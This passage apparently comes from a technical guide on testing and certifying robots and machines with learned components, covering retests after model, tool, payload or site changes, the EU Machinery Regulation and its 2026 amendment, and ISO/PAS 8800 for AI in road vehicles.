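Test results apply to the system and conditions that the engineers tested. The table lists what to recheck after four common changes.

| Change | Limits | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Range, units and timing of its commands; computing time, if stopping distances depend on it | Joint failures of all channels |
| New tool | Sharpness, reach and contact force | Whether the tool blocks a sensor's view |
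| Heavier payload | Speed, braking distance and the result of a power cut | Whether all channels use the new weight |
| New site | Floor grip, slopes, power supply and who may be present | Joint failures with local light, weather and objects |

A model update needs little testing if safety depends on a physical limit. The update does not change a motor that stalls at 100 newtons, so testers only have to confirm that the new model has not changed what the rest of the system receives. If safety depends on the model's own failure rate of one in 10,000, every update needs another 30,000 trials, or 360,000 a year with monthly updates.

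Redundant channels need a new joint test whenever one of them changes, even if the new version is more accurate. A developer who retrains both networks on the same new images may reduce each network's errors but make the remaining errors more alike. The test data should also be new. Developers who see the same test images after every update will gradually adapt the model to them, without necessarily improving it on other images. The National Academies recommend that a separate team specify and collect the verification data.

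A new tool or payload changes a robot's permitted speed, so the engineers have to repeat the contact calculation and measurements. The change can also affect how well the network performs. The National Academies describe a robot whose success rate at grasping objects drops drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes.

Moving any learned component to a new site can have the same effect. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed at one with very different patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas. Cases that were rare in the training data may be common there, so the error rate rises even though the model is unchanged. A trial period in which the system only makes recommendations can reveal this before it harms anyone.

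### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into use in the EU, including most industrial robots. It does not cover road vehicles, aircraft or ships, apart from some machinery mounted on them. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) moved the date of application from 14 to 20 January 2027. The older Machinery Directive applies until 19 January, and according to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transitional phase in which manufacturers can choose between the two.

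The Regulation ranks ways of reducing risk in the same order as ISO 12100. Several of its requirements bear directly on the tests above:

- Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable, and the manufacturer has to supply any special equipment and, where appropriate, the test procedures.
- Losing or regaining power, or a network connection, must not create a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding.
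- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with "self-evolving behaviour", designed to work with some autonomy, must stay within its defined task and movement space.

The Regulation also requires that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". A learned controller will make errors, so its designer can hardly meet this requirement without a limit, a guard or a backup outside the model. But the control-system requirements include no failure rate or method for proving that two channels are independent, so the assessor must decide how much evidence is enough.

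Records can help with that decision. The machine must log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, covering five years from each upload. Self-evolving machines must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep the data available for one year. Both records exist only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, so a manufacturer who wants to study disagreements between channels should plan a separate log.

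Many changes that call for new tests do not count as a "substantial modification" under the Regulation. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A model update that the manufacturer planned is therefore not a substantial modification, even if it changes which images the network gets wrong.

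Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU published a regulation amending both the AI Act, its general law on AI, and the Machinery Regulation. The law firm Cooley explains that most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to add relevant health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and under the amending law these are expected to apply by 2 August 2028. Later versions of a machine that an assessor accepts in early 2027 may therefore have to meet further requirements.

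The delays to the AI Act do not postpone the Regulation's start date, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a September summary of a trade-magazine guide. None of the five ISO documents on humanoid and legged robots covered in the guide had yet been published. Makers will have to show that these robots meet the Regulation without a finished standard written for machines that balance.

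### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification, not a law. According to the scope clause published by BSI, it applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. It addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in the AI. An assessor can check whether a test plan covers all three causes, since one measure may not address them all. For example, adding a second identical computer helps only with random hardware errors.

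The specification also covers interactions with AI outside the vehicle, such as a roadside system that detects objects, but not the development of that system. If a car brakes in response to warnings from a roadside camera, the carmaker has to test what the car does when a warning is wrong, late or missing.

The scope clause describes the aim as a convincing claim that there is no unreasonable risk, but it sets no failure rate. According to Burton, ISO 21448, which manufacturers use alongside it, requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each safety goal and targets for the tests that support it. A manufacturer that sets the criterion at "one in 100 million" has to explain how its evidence will demonstrate that rate, and 30,000 tests of each of two networks are too few to do so.
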